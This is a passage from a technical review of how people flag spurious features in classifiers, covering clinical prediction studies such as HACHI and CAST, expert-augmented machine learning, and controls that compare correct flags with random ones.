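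Kerrigan and colleagues did not correct the classifier, so its accuracy can't be compared with SHIFT's. But their study shows how much work the SHIFT experiment's setup saved. Marks and colleagues had 67 latents to judge and knew that gender was the problem, while the students had thousands and didn't know whether there was a problem.

### Who knew the right answer

| Experiment | Where the fault came from | Who judged the features |
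|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | Names and headers in real posts, which the researchers knew about | Crowd workers |
| FIND, religious posts | Names in the same collection | Crowd workers |
| FIND, abusive posts | A known bias in the data | Crowd workers, then one annotator |
| Film reviews and sentence pairs | Whatever the models had learned | Earlier annotators, who saw no model |
| XMD | Known bias for hate speech; whatever the model had learned for sentiment | Existing annotations and a word list |
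| SHIFT | Planted by the choice of biographies | The researchers |
| Benchmark based on SHIFT | Planted in the same way | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a program with gender labels |

In most of these experiments, the researchers had planted the fault or chosen data that they already knew contained one. They did this because measuring the improvement required test texts in which the misleading feature no longer predicted the label. The results therefore show how well people can remove a serious fault when there is one. On clothing reviews, which had no obvious fault, the crowd's flags hardly changed anything.

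Most of the tasks also relied on knowledge that ordinary readers have. Anyone can see that "Keith" has nothing to do with atheism, that "she" is irrelevant to a person's medical qualifications, and that "amazing" is praise. The judges did not need to know how the texts came to be written. Readers do much worse when that knowledge matters, as with the word "problems" in favourable product reviews.

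## Results in clinical prediction

Spurious entries are harder to identify in medical records than in reviews or short biographies, because whether an entry is spurious often depends on who wrote it, when and why. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of experts making these judgments. Two teams of clinicians and data scientists each built a model over several rounds, using a system called HACHI.

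A HACHI model is a short list of yes-or-no questions about a patient's notes, such as whether they mention a headache. Each "yes" adds a fixed weight to the log odds of the outcome, or subtracts one. A language model does most of the work of finding good questions:

1. It lists the key phrases in each patient's notes, and a simple statistical model picks out the phrases that best predict the outcome.
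2. It proposes new questions, using those phrases and its own medical knowledge.
3. It answers every proposed question for every patient.
4. A program takes one place in the list at a time and swaps in the best new question if this raises the AUC on a validation set.

After ten repetitions, the team looks at the questions, their weights and the patients the model got wrong. It then changes the instructions, the data or the program, and starts another round. The teams spent about one to two hours reviewing each round. This task is very different from the one in the study of 457 clinicians, who mostly failed to notice a biased model while diagnosing one patient after another.

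### Four rounds on brain injury in children

Emergency doctors must decide which children with a head injury need a CT scan. A scan can reveal bleeding in the brain, but its radiation can cause cancer. One emergency clinician, one data analyst and three data scientists built a five-question model to predict which children would be diagnosed with a traumatic brain injury. They started with 400 children who had the diagnosis and 400 who didn't, from the Oakland and Mission Bay campuses of one children's hospital.

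| Round | Questions and weights | AUC | What the team objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness 2.70; brain bleed 1.74; neurological event 1.58; note mentions a Glasgow Coma Scale score 1.23; seizure-free 1.10 | 0.92 | Writing style; information from after the scan |
| 2 | Loss of consciousness 3.46; normal Glasgow score and aged 2 or over 1.50; convulsions 1.04; altered mental state 0.82; cranial nerves intact −0.65 | 0.90 | Weights in the wrong direction |
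| 3 | Loss of consciousness 4.34; history of mild brain injury 1.41; bruise at the back of the head 1.21; vision changes 1.07; intact memory −0.53 | 0.90 | Poor results at Mission Bay |
| 4 | Loss of consciousness 1.58; altered mental state 0.73; headache 0.25; head injury 0.08; normal gait −0.22 | 0.91 | |

The first model did better than the team expected. It used whether a note mentioned a score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of how alert a patient is, but not the score itself. The team rejected this feature because it reflected how staff write notes.

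The feature "brain bleed" is highly relevant to brain injury, but doctors usually learn of a bleed from the scan, and the model is supposed to help decide whether to scan. The team had tried to prevent this leakage by using only notes from before the scan, but they found that half of the patients with this feature had come from another emergency department and already had a diagnosis or scan results. Others had results in notes that the time filter had missed. The team removed all these patients, which left 304 children with a brain injury. They also told the language model to ask only about the patient.

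The new wording did not fully solve the first problem. In the second model, a *normal* Glasgow score raised the predicted risk. Feng and colleagues say this weight contradicts clinical intuition, but it could reflect the rejected feature, whether a note mentions a score at all, because any note that reports a normal score also mentions one.

Suppose staff record the score only when they are worried. Of 1,000 children, 600 have no recorded score and a 2% risk of brain injury, 300 have a normal score and a 6% risk, and 100 have an abnormal score and a 40% risk. If another question, such as the one about altered mental state, already identifies the children with abnormal scores, the remaining comparison is between 6% and 2%, so a normal score roughly triples the predicted odds of injury. Similarly, "seizure-free" may have had a positive weight in the first round because staff are more likely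 to write it about a child they have been watching for seizures.

For the third round, the data scientists changed the program so that it accepted a question only if its weight had the expected sign. An objection from the clinical team prompted the change, but the expected sign for each question came from the language model. The AUC stayed at 0.90.

The team then compared the two campuses and found an AUC of 0.93 at Oakland but only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Three quarters of the patients came from Oakland, a trauma centre that receives more severe cases. Loss of consciousness was a very good predictor there and a poor one at Mission Bay. In the last round, the team gave the two campuses equal weight in training. The AUC rose to 0.86 at Mission Bay and stayed at 0.93 at Oakland.

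### Flags, data repair and reweighting

On the cleaned data, the overall AUC rose from 0.88 for the first model to 0.91 after four rounds of expert review. The first model's original AUC was 0.92, but that figure came from patients whose notes revealed the outcome it was meant to predict, so it is not a fair baseline.

| Change | Type of change | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the first model without the leaked cases | Data repair | 0.92 | 0.88 |
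| Retrain on clean data, asking only about the patient | Data repair and a flag | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Require the expected sign for each weight | A flag about direction | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Give the campuses equal weight | Reweighting | 0.90 overall, 0.71 at Mission Bay | 0.91 overall, 0.86 at Mission Bay |

Flags, in the narrow sense of statements that the model shouldn't use a feature or should use it differently, account for at most two points of AUC, and nobody separated their effect from that of the cleaner training data. However, the flag on "brain bleed" led the team to the leaked cases, and without it they would have kept believing that the AUC was 0.92.

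The largest gain came from reweighting loss of consciousness, which is a legitimate predictor at both campuses. A form that offered only "use" and "don't use" would not have captured anything useful about it.

It's also not obvious why reweighting helped so much. The weight on loss of consciousness fell from 4.34 to 1.58, so a "yes" now multiplies the odds by about 5 instead of 77. But AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, and if every answer is yes or no, both models rank every child who lost consciousness above every child who didn't. In the third model, the lowest score with loss of consciousness is 4.34 − 0.53 = 3.81, and the highest without it is 1.41 + 1.21 + 1.07 = 3.69. In the fourth, the figures are 1.36 and 1.06. The better ranking at Mission Bay must therefore come from the other four questions, which also changed, or from a slight change in the question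 about consciousness.

The figure for Mission Bay is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, gave it as 0.80 instead of 0.86. The team also saw results on held-out patients after each round, so its later choices could have worked better for those patients than for others.

Specificity, the share of children without a brain injury whom the model correctly clears, improved more steadily. The earlier version of the paper reports specificities of 48%, 62%, 75% and 81% for the four rounds, with the threshold set so that each model caught about 91% of the injuries. These estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 33% to 89% for the third round.

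Feng and colleagues also compared the final model with PECARN, the rule doctors most often use for this decision. PECARN had an AUC of 0.75 and cleared 56% of the uninjured children while catching 94% of the injuries. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PECARN, because a language model had to answer its questions from the notes. PECARN's designers also wanted it to miss almost no injuries, and a model that misses 9% could not replace it at that threshold. A model built from a list of risk factors that a medical search tool produced in one pass, without review, is a more informative comparison. That model had an AUC of 0.85.

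### A result that was too good

The brain-bleed leak is not unusual. For *(De)troubling transparency*, Winter and Carusi (2022) interviewed a data scientist, a clinician and a biomedical scientist who were developing a program that uses hospital records to find people with idiopathic pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare lung disease. An early version performed very well, which the data scientist said is "usually an alarm bell."

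The data scientist asked the two experts to review the model's outputs without telling them how accurate it was. The clinician explained that hospitals often give these patients other diagnosis codes for years, some of them wrong, and record the correct code shortly before referring them to a specialist centre. A model given this code detects the disease very well, but only in patients whose doctors have already diagnosed it.

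Deleting the code isn't enough, because other entries from the same period reflect the same suspicion. The day before a diagnosis, a doctor may only be waiting for a final test. The team therefore also had to choose an index date, the point in each patient's history from which the model makes its prediction. The task is trivial if that date is too late and may be impossible if it is many years too early. To choose a date in between, the data scientist needed the clinician's knowledge of how patients move through the health system.

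The study can't show how much this improved the model, because it has only three interviews and no performance figures. But it shows a division of labour that also worked for the HACHI team. The data scientist noticed that the result was implausible, and the clinician knew which entry could explain it.

### Kidney injury after surgery

In the second HACHI study, an anaesthetist, a data analyst and two data scientists built a ten-question model to predict which adults would develop acute kidney injury within a week of general surgery. They used anaesthetists' preoperative notes on 800 patients who developed the condition and 800 who did not. They also tested the model on a second, later set of patients, from April to December 2024.

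| Round | Main change | AUC, first period | AUC, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Ask about the surgery as well as the patient; add the clinician's suggestions | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Define each question precisely; consider medication | 0.73 | 0.76 |

In this study, the experts helped mainly by adding features. Under the default instructions, the language model looked for characteristics of the patient and so left out the operation. The team pointed out that the type of surgery often matters more. The second model included features for exploratory abdominal surgery, high-risk surgery and minimally invasive surgery, and its AUC was ten points higher in the first period and sixteen points higher in the later one.

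Clinicians could easily disagree about whether surgery is "high-risk", so the new question in the third round gave examples, such as an expected blood loss of more than 500 millilitres. Feng and colleagues suggest that this precision made the answers more consistent and so raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.73. The results for later patients don't support this, since their AUC fell slightly. Precise questions are still useful if clinicians will answer them at the bedside. The clinician's suggestion about medication had little visible effect, as none of the ten final questions is mainly about drugs.

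A one-off list of 30 risk factors from the medical search tool reached 0.70 in the first period, matching the team's second model. In the later period it scored 0.67, compared with the team's 0.77. The later result is better evidence for expert review than the earlier one because the team had not used these patients to develop the model. However, it is evidence about missing features and has little bearing on spurious ones.

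Even the final model is weak. At a threshold that detects 92% of kidney injuries, it correctly rules out injury in only 31% of the patients who don't develop one, compared with 27% for the one-off list.

### Suppressing template text in discharge notes

HACHI models are small enough for a person to read in full. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) worked with larger networks that use whole discharge notes to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Their method, CAST, targets the kind of feature that T stands for at hospital A, such as separators, section headings and standard phrases.

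CAST subtracts unwanted sparse autoencoder latents during training, much as concept ablation fine-tuning does.

Mu and Chen used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rather than a clinician, to choose which latents to suppress. For each latent, Gemini described what the ten passages that activated it most had in common and classified this as related or unrelated to mortality. Mu and Chen ran this step three times and suppressed a latent only if Gemini labelled it a formatting or de-identification artefact, unrelated to mortality, every time. About half of the latents labelled artefacts at least once met this standard. The suppressed latents responded to line breaks, semicolons, ticked boxes and the placeholders that replace names and dates in research copies of the notes.

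The data were 49,832 discharge notes from intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, about 3.7% of whom died within 30 days. Mu and Chen tested two networks, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, and applied CAST at layer 8 or layer 11 of each. They also tried a much simpler method, removing the visible artefacts from the text before training. The table shows the AUC for the two main types of autoencoder, TopK and Matryoshka.

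| Network and layer | Ordinary training | Artefacts removed from the text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

CAST raised the AUC in five of the eight comparisons and lowered it slightly in the other three. When Mu and Chen resampled the test patients 10,000 times, four of the gains were statistically significant. The gains were largest for ClinicalBERT, which was initially the weaker network. Cleaning the text worked almost as well as CAST in the first row but lowered the AUC in the other three.

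With CAST, F1 rose in all eight comparisons when the model predicted death for every patient with an estimated risk above 50%, but most of this apparent gain came from a shift in the estimated risks, not from a better ability to tell patients apart. For Longformer at layer 11 with the TopK autoencoder, F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.28 at this arbitrary threshold. With thresholds chosen on validation data, it was 0.33 without CAST and 0.34 with it, and none of the eight changes was a statistically significant improvement.

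Mu and Chen also report that the predicted risks became more realistic. One of their measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). CAST improved it in seven of the eight comparisons. The best CAST model scored 0.051, compared with 0.082 to 0.191 for the ordinary models. However, a model that gave every patient in the test set the same risk of 3.6% would score 0.036 × 0.964 = 0.035, better than any of them. The training procedure counted each death more than 25 times as heavily as each survival, which pushes the estimated risks far too high. Developers can usually correct this by rescaling the probabilities, without any flags.

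The choice of latents seems to matter. In one experiment with ClinicalBERT, blocking artefact latents improved the predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related latents made them worse. Blocking randomly chosen latents as well would have been useful, since removing signs of serious illness is bound to make predictions worse. Mu and Chen also trained each model with only one random seed, so some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance in training, which resampling patients can't detect.

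Agreement between three runs of the same language model shows that it is consistent, but it could be consistently wrong. Mu and Chen list the latents with the most influence on the predictions, and a clinician would probably question some of them:

- One latent that raises the predicted risk of death carries the label "COPD exacerbation", a worsening of chronic lung disease. The sample passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage. That reads like standard advice to patients on when to call the doctor.
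- The latent with the largest upward effect responds to a soft abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds. This is a normal finding.
- Another latent raises the risk when the note says that the patient's condition has improved.

The first may be the kind of template text that CAST is meant to suppress but didn't, because it was labeled clinical. The other two could reflect something real that the short passages don't show. Mu and Chen say clinicians should check the labels, and this list would be a good place to start.

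Mu and Chen also applied the trained models to 42,548 older notes from the same hospital. The pattern was similar, with CAST raising ClinicalBERT's AUC by 0.006 to 0.024 and changing Longformer's by −0.020 to +0.005. The study didn't test the models at a second hospital. Suppressing a template's wording should help most where the template is different, so these data may understate the benefit, but nobody has measured it.

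### Ranking patients instead of judging features

Clinicians can also compare groups of patients, which is closer to their ordinary work than judging a feature. Efstathios Gennatas and colleagues introduced this approach, called expert-augmented machine learning, in 2020. They asked clinicians to assess the risk of death for groups of intensive-care patients, and compared the answers with the death rates in the data. The largest disagreements led them to a miscoded variable and a hidden confounder, a factor missing from the model that distorted the link between a feature and death.

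Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, applied this five-step method to children on ventilators. Their model predicts whether doctors will have successfully removed the breathing tube 12 hours later.

1. A program learns many small decision trees and turns them into rules, each of which defines a group of patients, such as "under 10 years old and breathing fewer than 30 times a minute". A second program selects the most useful rules. Here it kept 46 of 96.
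2. Clinicians see how each group differs from all the patients and say whether its chance of success is higher or lower, on a five-point scale.
3. The developer ranks the groups twice from the lowest chance of success to the highest, once by actual success rate and once by the clinicians' average answer.
4. For each rule, the developer computes D = (model rank − expert rank) / SD, where SD is the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers. Disagreement with the model counts for more when the clinicians agree with each other.
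5. The developer refits the model, either shrinking each rule's weight according to the size of D or dropping the rules with the most extreme values.

Twelve attending physicians, seven trainee specialists, four nurses and two respiratory therapists took part, and typically needed about 20 minutes. They mostly agreed with the data. The largest disagreement was over children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours and were less sedated than average. In the data, this group had a success rate of zero, the lowest of all (rank 1). The clinicians ranked its chance of success among the highest (43 of 46). With an SD of 0.65, D was (1 − 43)/0.65, or about −65.

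The clinicians were right to doubt the rule based on the group's 0% success rate, though they had seen none of the new data. The group's success rate was 20% in later patients from the same unit and 40% in a second hospital's unit. Digitale and colleagues suggest that the populations differed. The training group may also have been too small to give a reliable rate.

The effect on the whole model was small. In the unit where the model was trained, its AUC went from 0.817 to 0.814, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second unit, the AUC rose from 0.791 to 0.799, which means the model would correctly rank about eight more of every thousand pairs of patients. We would expect this pattern from removing spurious rules, which should help in a new unit but not in the original one. But these figures are for the best of seven versions of the method, and a developer without data from the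 second unit could not have known which version to pick.

*Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* describes a more recent early-warning system for intensive care that uses a similar procedure. A program cut 3,198 rules to 389, and experts then helped choose which of those to keep before the model was retrained.

### Letting experts choose the laboratory tests

Experts can also choose the features before training. In *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge*, Roe, Jawa and colleagues (2020) did this for a model that predicts in-hospital death among intensive-care patients with asthma, aiming to steer it away from spurious correlations.

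A program found 753 sequences, common enough to study, in which a laboratory value was recorded before and after a treatment. Three of the researchers judged whether the treatment could plausibly affect the test and whether the combination was relevant to asthma. They kept 82 sequences, which involved 11 laboratory tests. Roe and colleagues then compared models that used these 11 tests with models that used 42 tests or a smaller set chosen by statistical ranking.

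| Laboratory tests in the model | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 16 chosen by ranking | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 8 chosen by ranking | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 11 chosen by experts | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The model using the 11 tests chosen by the experts did almost as well as the one using all 42, and slightly better than the one using the 16 that the ranking favoured. The experts' choices evidently contained information that the ranking didn't. But all the patients came from one hospital, so the experiment can't show whether the experts removed any spurious correlations.

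Experts who choose features this way may also leave out variables whose importance nobody recognises, which worried the clinician in Winter and Carusi's study. Reviewers judging each feature's relevance to asthma, for example, would be unlikely to keep the hour of a blood test.

### When the records reflect treatment

The methods above would all have flagged the asthma rule in the old pneumonia data. In expert-augmented machine learning, D would have been large, because clinicians would have ranked patients with asthma as high-risk and those patients ranked as low-risk in the data. HACHI's check on signs would also have caught the rule. But neither method would have corrected it. Expert-augmented machine learning shrinks or drops a rule, and the check on signs rejects the question. The model then relies less on asthma as evidence of low risk, but it doesn't learn that asthma raises risk.

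A developer could go further and reverse the effect by hand. Tools such as GAM Changer let people redraw a model's risk curves, but the developer would still have to guess how high to draw the curve for asthma.

Large disagreements also need interpretation, because the clinicians may be mistaken. They may be thinking of how ill a group of patients is, while the data record how the group fared after treatment, so both can be correct. If a developer automatically shrinks every rule with a large D, the model will also lose some patterns that are real, surprising and useful.

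Decisions already under way cause a related problem. When doctors think that a child will soon breathe unaided, they begin to turn down the ventilator. A model that uses the new settings can predict success very well, but only because those settings reflect what the doctors have already decided. Digitale and colleagues therefore made the model predict the outcome 12 hours ahead and left out data from roughly the last 12 hours before the tube came out. Like the choice of an index date for the lung disease, this removes a whole class of features, including ones that nobody would have thought to flag. It can't remove the effects of earlier decisions. In CAST, a latent for palliative care was among the strongest predictors of death, and it partly reflects a doctor's judgement that the patient could not be cured.

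### When template text carries real information

The hardest features to flag are part artefact and part signal. In the discharge notes that Mu and Chen used, the strongest signs of survival included the phrase "activity status: ambulatory - independent". It looks like a line from a standard form, but it also records that the patient can walk without help, so a clinician could reasonably call it either an artefact or a legitimate predictor.

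Suppose staff at hospital A fill in this line carefully, entering "independent" for 90% of the patients who survive and 40% of those who die. The entry then multiplies the odds of survival by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. Hospital B uses the same form, but on half of its wards the computer enters "independent" for everyone. The word now appears for 95% of survivors and 70% of the patients who die, so it should multiply the odds by only 1.36, and its weight in log odds should fall from 0.81 to 0.31. The model will be overconfident at B if the clinician answers "use", and will lose real information if the answer is "don't use".

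Someone who knows B's computer system could warn the developer that the line is less reliable there, but probably couldn't say how much less. To find out, the developer needs some records from B. The brain-injury team had the same problem with loss of consciousness. They could find a better model for Mission Bay because a quarter of their patients came from there.

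## Checking the corrected model and comparing it with alternatives

A developer could also use records from hospital B to test whether a correction has worked. Without them, the developer can still learn something from hospital A's notes by checking the model's predictions for patients for whom the flagged feature suggests the wrong prediction, or by editing the feature and seeing whether the prediction changes.

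### Groups, other hospitals and edits

The table shows the results of these checks for three models from the running example: the original, the model refitted without T but with the second template line U, and the model that uses only the clinical sign S. "Switching" a line means deleting it where it appears and adding it where it doesn't.

| Features in the model | All notes at A | A's notes where T points the wrong way | Notes from B | Predictions that change when T is switched | Predictions that change when both lines are switched |
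|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, U and S | 90% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| U and S | 86% | 5% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| S only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Overall accuracy at A ranks the models in the wrong order. The model with U and S would pass a test that switches only T, because it no longer uses T. Its accuracy on the exceptions would reveal the problem, since U misleads it about nearly all the same patients as T does. A developer who tests a model by editing notes should therefore switch the whole template or also check accuracy on the exceptions.

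A has 100 exceptions in every 1,000 notes, which is plenty, but real datasets can have far fewer. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) imitated medical projects with little data by limiting most of their datasets to 1,000 images. The 200 validation images included only two from each of the rarest groups. Accuracy in such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a classifier that guesses will get both images right a quarter of the time. They conclude that having so few images makes it unreliable to choose between models or training settings.

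A small sample from B is much more informative. The original model and the S-only model disagree on half of B's notes, and the S-only model is right on about 80% of those. In a sample of 40 notes, a developer can expect the models to disagree on about 20, with the S-only model right on about 16 of them. If the models were equally good, the S-only model would be right on 16 or more of 20 disagreements less than 1% of the time. Later notes from A would help only if staff had since changed the template. Pooling results from the two hospitals can hide the problem, as happened in the HACHI study until the results were separated by campus.

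For text, a program can do the editing. *UNMASK* uses one language model to remove a suspicious pattern with as few changes as possible. A short program then checks that the pattern is gone, and a language model from another company checks that the correct label hasn't changed. *UNMASK* counts the pattern as exploited if removing it lowers the classifier's average probability for the label linked to it by a clear margin. In an audit of 100 edited texts, 94 kept the right label.

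The test is stricter than looking for correlations. In one collection of sentence pairs, those with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had ten times the odds of being a contradiction, but neither of the two classifiers that *UNMASK* tested relied on this pattern. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, one classifier relied on nine and the other on six. But the measured effect may overstate the influence of any one pattern, because an edit can't keep everything else in a text fixed and the program often removes several patterns together.

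Edits are harder to interpret in medicine. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) points out that sensitive attributes may be causally linked with disease. So if a prediction changes when someone edits the patient's age, the model could be using age properly.

### What a fall in accuracy at home means

In the reverse case described earlier, T is a sound laboratory result and S is a local abbreviation. Deleting T has the same effects on accuracy at A. But at B, where T still matches 90% of outcomes and S now matches only half, deleting T lowers accuracy from 90% to 50%.

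So every check on A's own notes gives the same result whether the flag was right or wrong. These checks can show that a model has stopped using T, but not whether it should have.

The size of the fall doesn't help either. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested corrections on pictures of clothes pasted onto photographs. They planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that depended on the garment, or a colour cast over the whole picture. Corrections that raised accuracy on pictures with random shortcuts often lowered it or left it unchanged on pictures where the shortcut still worked. They warn against treating this as simple failure.

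### Better explanations without better behaviour

A developer might also check whether the corrected model's highlights now fall in sensible places. This is weak evidence, especially if training rewarded the model for placing them there.

Dembinsky and colleagues compared two ways of using an outline of the garment. One trains the network on extra copies that show only the garment. The other penalises highlights outside the garment or rewards highlights that match the outline. Adding the garment-only copies raised accuracy on pictures with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 points on average. The highlight-based methods raised it by at most 1.6 points, though they increased the share of the highlight on the garment by up to 14 points. These gains are probably overestimates, because for each method the paper reports the setting that scored best on the same test pictures.

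They also measured more directly what the networks relied on, by showing them the garment without the shortcut and the shortcut without the garment. The first accuracy minus the second is positive if the network relies more on the garment. Training on the garment alone gave the most reliable improvement on this measure too, but only when the shortcut could be separated from the garment. For example, outlining the garment doesn't remove a colour cast that also covers it.

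In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) tried to stop a network trained on skin-lesion photographs from relying on coloured patches that appear beside some lesions. One method penalised the network whenever its Grad-CAM map marked a patch. The marked share of the patch area fell from 35.2% to 0.9% on Grad-CAM maps, but only from 63.6% to 34.7% on maps made with LIME, which the training had not used. Accuracy was 88.4% before and after.

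The unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the network still used the patches. Friedrich and colleagues had excluded pictures with patches from the test set, so a network that ignored patches and one that relied on them might have made the same predictions. Pasting patches beside malignant lesions would have been a more direct test. The new maps still helped find the next problem, since some now highlighted the dark corners of the photographs, which nobody had flagged.

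Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, try to make highlights a better training signal by training for stable highlights as well as for less reliance on shortcuts. They report 20% fewer misclassifications than the best earlier methods. This is better evidence than a tidier highlight map would be, because it measures test errors.

### Would random flags have worked as well?

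A correction can improve a model for reasons unrelated to the features people flagged, because penalties, extra training data and a second round of training all change a network. To find out what the flags contributed, a developer can repeat the whole procedure with meaningless flags and compare the results.

Friedrich and colleagues did this for six methods of explanatory interactive learning, using the handwritten digits with misleading grey squares on which Ross and colleagues had tested the gradient penalty. The uncorrected network scored 78.9%. Arbitrary flags marked a small rectangle that touched neither the digit nor the square, and incomplete flags marked only part of the right region. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points.

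| Method | Arbitrary flags | Incomplete flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 |
| Penalty based on influence functions | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 |
| CDEP, a penalty on the flagged region's contribution | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 |
| HINT, a reward for highlighting the digit | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 |
| Altered copies, as in CAIPI | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 |

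All six methods look about equally good when tested only with correct flags. But CDEP gained almost as much from arbitrary flags, so nearly all of its improvement came from something other than the flags' content. The method based on influence functions ruined the network when given bad flags. Altered copies did no harm with arbitrary flags, but they needed flags covering the whole square, because a copy that randomises only half of the square still contains the other half.

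On similar pictures of clothes, CDEP gained 12.2 points from arbitrary flags and 18.4 from correct ones. On the same pictures, HINT lost 0.1 points with correct flags but gained 21 with incomplete ones. This is hard to explain and is a reason not to rely on a single dataset. No people took part, so the study shows how good and bad flags affect the methods, but not which kind people give.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, did include a person. Their method has four steps:

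1. A program alters a training picture just enough to change the classifier's answer.
2. A teacher compares the two pictures and says whether the correct answer has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the classifier was relying on something irrelevant. The program adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier and starts again.

They compared four teachers on artificial pictures of a small square on a plain background. The square's brightness determined the class, and the background's brightness was correlated with the class. The teachers were a human, an "oracle" network trained on data without the spurious correlation, a program given the square's location, and a random teacher that accepted or rejected each picture with equal probability. After one round, the human, the oracle and the program all improved the classifier, the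 oracle most of all, while the random teacher reduced its accuracy to chance.

This rules out the possibility that the extra pictures would have helped however they were labelled. It is less informative about how much careful judgement helps, because a random teacher adds wrong labels to the training data, which can easily make a classifier worse. The comparison didn't include a teacher who always answers "unchanged", which would have been a harder baseline to beat. When a classifier relies almost entirely on the background, most of the altered pictures will have a new background and the same square, so this teacher would usually be right without looking.

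The teacher also needs useful pictures to look at. On slides of possible breast cancer, accuracy was 78.7% with the program Bender and colleagues preferred for altering the pictures, between 48.4% and 55.3% with three older programs, and 55.3% for the uncorrected classifier.

If a correction deletes features, the matching control deletes the same number of other features. Suppose a clinician flags 20 of 200 features, and deleting them raises accuracy at B from 60% to 68%. The developer then restores them, deletes 20 random others with similar weights, and gets an average of 65% over 100 repeats. Only three of the eight points came from the clinician's choice of features. This control also helps explain a bad result. In one CBDebug experiment, deleting flagged concepts without retraining roughly halved worst-group accuracy. Random deletions would show whether the flags were poor or whether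 deleting that many concepts would do similar damage whichever ones were chosen.

A developer can also give a language model the same list and instructions. If its flags work as well as the clinician's, the clinician's review added no benefit that this test could measure. But the test has to include features like T, where the right answer depends on how one hospital writes its notes.

### When removing T pays

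The earlier calculation for a clinician who is unsure about T can be adapted for a developer who has to supply one model to both hospitals. Removing T loses 10 points at A and gains 30 at B, so if b is the share of predictions made at B, average accuracy changes by

30b − 10(1 − b) = 40b − 10 points.

Removing T therefore pays when more than a quarter of the predictions are made at B.

Now suppose there is a chance r that the flag is wrong and T matches 90% of outcomes at B too, while S still matches 80%. Removing T then costs 10 points at both hospitals. The expected change becomes

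40b(1 − r) − 10 points,

so removal pays only if b(1 − r) is more than a quarter. If the flag has a 20% chance of being wrong, B has to account for more than 31% of the predictions. At 50%, B has to account for more than half. In general, if removal costs c points where the link holds and gains g where it fails, b(1 − r) has to exceed c / (c + g).

The developer can also use the formula to estimate the value of checking first. Suppose that B makes 40% of the predictions and the flag is as likely to be wrong as right. Removing T immediately changes average accuracy by 40 × 0.4 × 0.5 − 10 = −2 points. If the developer first collects enough notes from B to find out whether the flag is right, they will remove T half the time, gaining 6 points, and otherwise leave the model alone, for an average gain of 3 points.

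If the software can identify which hospital a note comes from, this trade-off is unnecessary, because A can keep the model with T and B can use the one without it. The calculation also counts all errors equally, but a hospital may care much more about failing to predict a death than about a false alarm.

### Retraining the last layer

The main alternative to asking people about a model's features is to label some cases by group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) observe in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network can learn the right features and still give them too little weight. They trained an ordinary network on Waterbirds and replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, so the network could recognise the birds well when the background gave no misleading cues.

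Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the whole network except its last layer. The developer fits a new last layer to a small set of labelled cases with equal numbers from every group, which amounts to logistic regression on the network's internal features. The table compares this with ordinary training and with the group-robust training that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they are close to the accuracy on new cases with the same mix of groups.

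| Dataset | Ordinary: worst group | Ordinary: average | New last layer: worst group | New last layer: average | Group-robust training: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 98.1% | 92.9% | 94.2% | 91.4% |
| Blond hair | 46.9% | 95.3% | 88.3% | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 82.8% | 74.7% | 82.1% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 92.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% | 69.9% |

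The method needs few resources and works well on these benchmarks, though it lowers average accuracy by one to five points. Like group-robust training, it requires someone to know already which feature is spurious. It also needs enough exceptions to the spurious correlation. If the smallest group has eight images, a balanced set of four groups has only 32.

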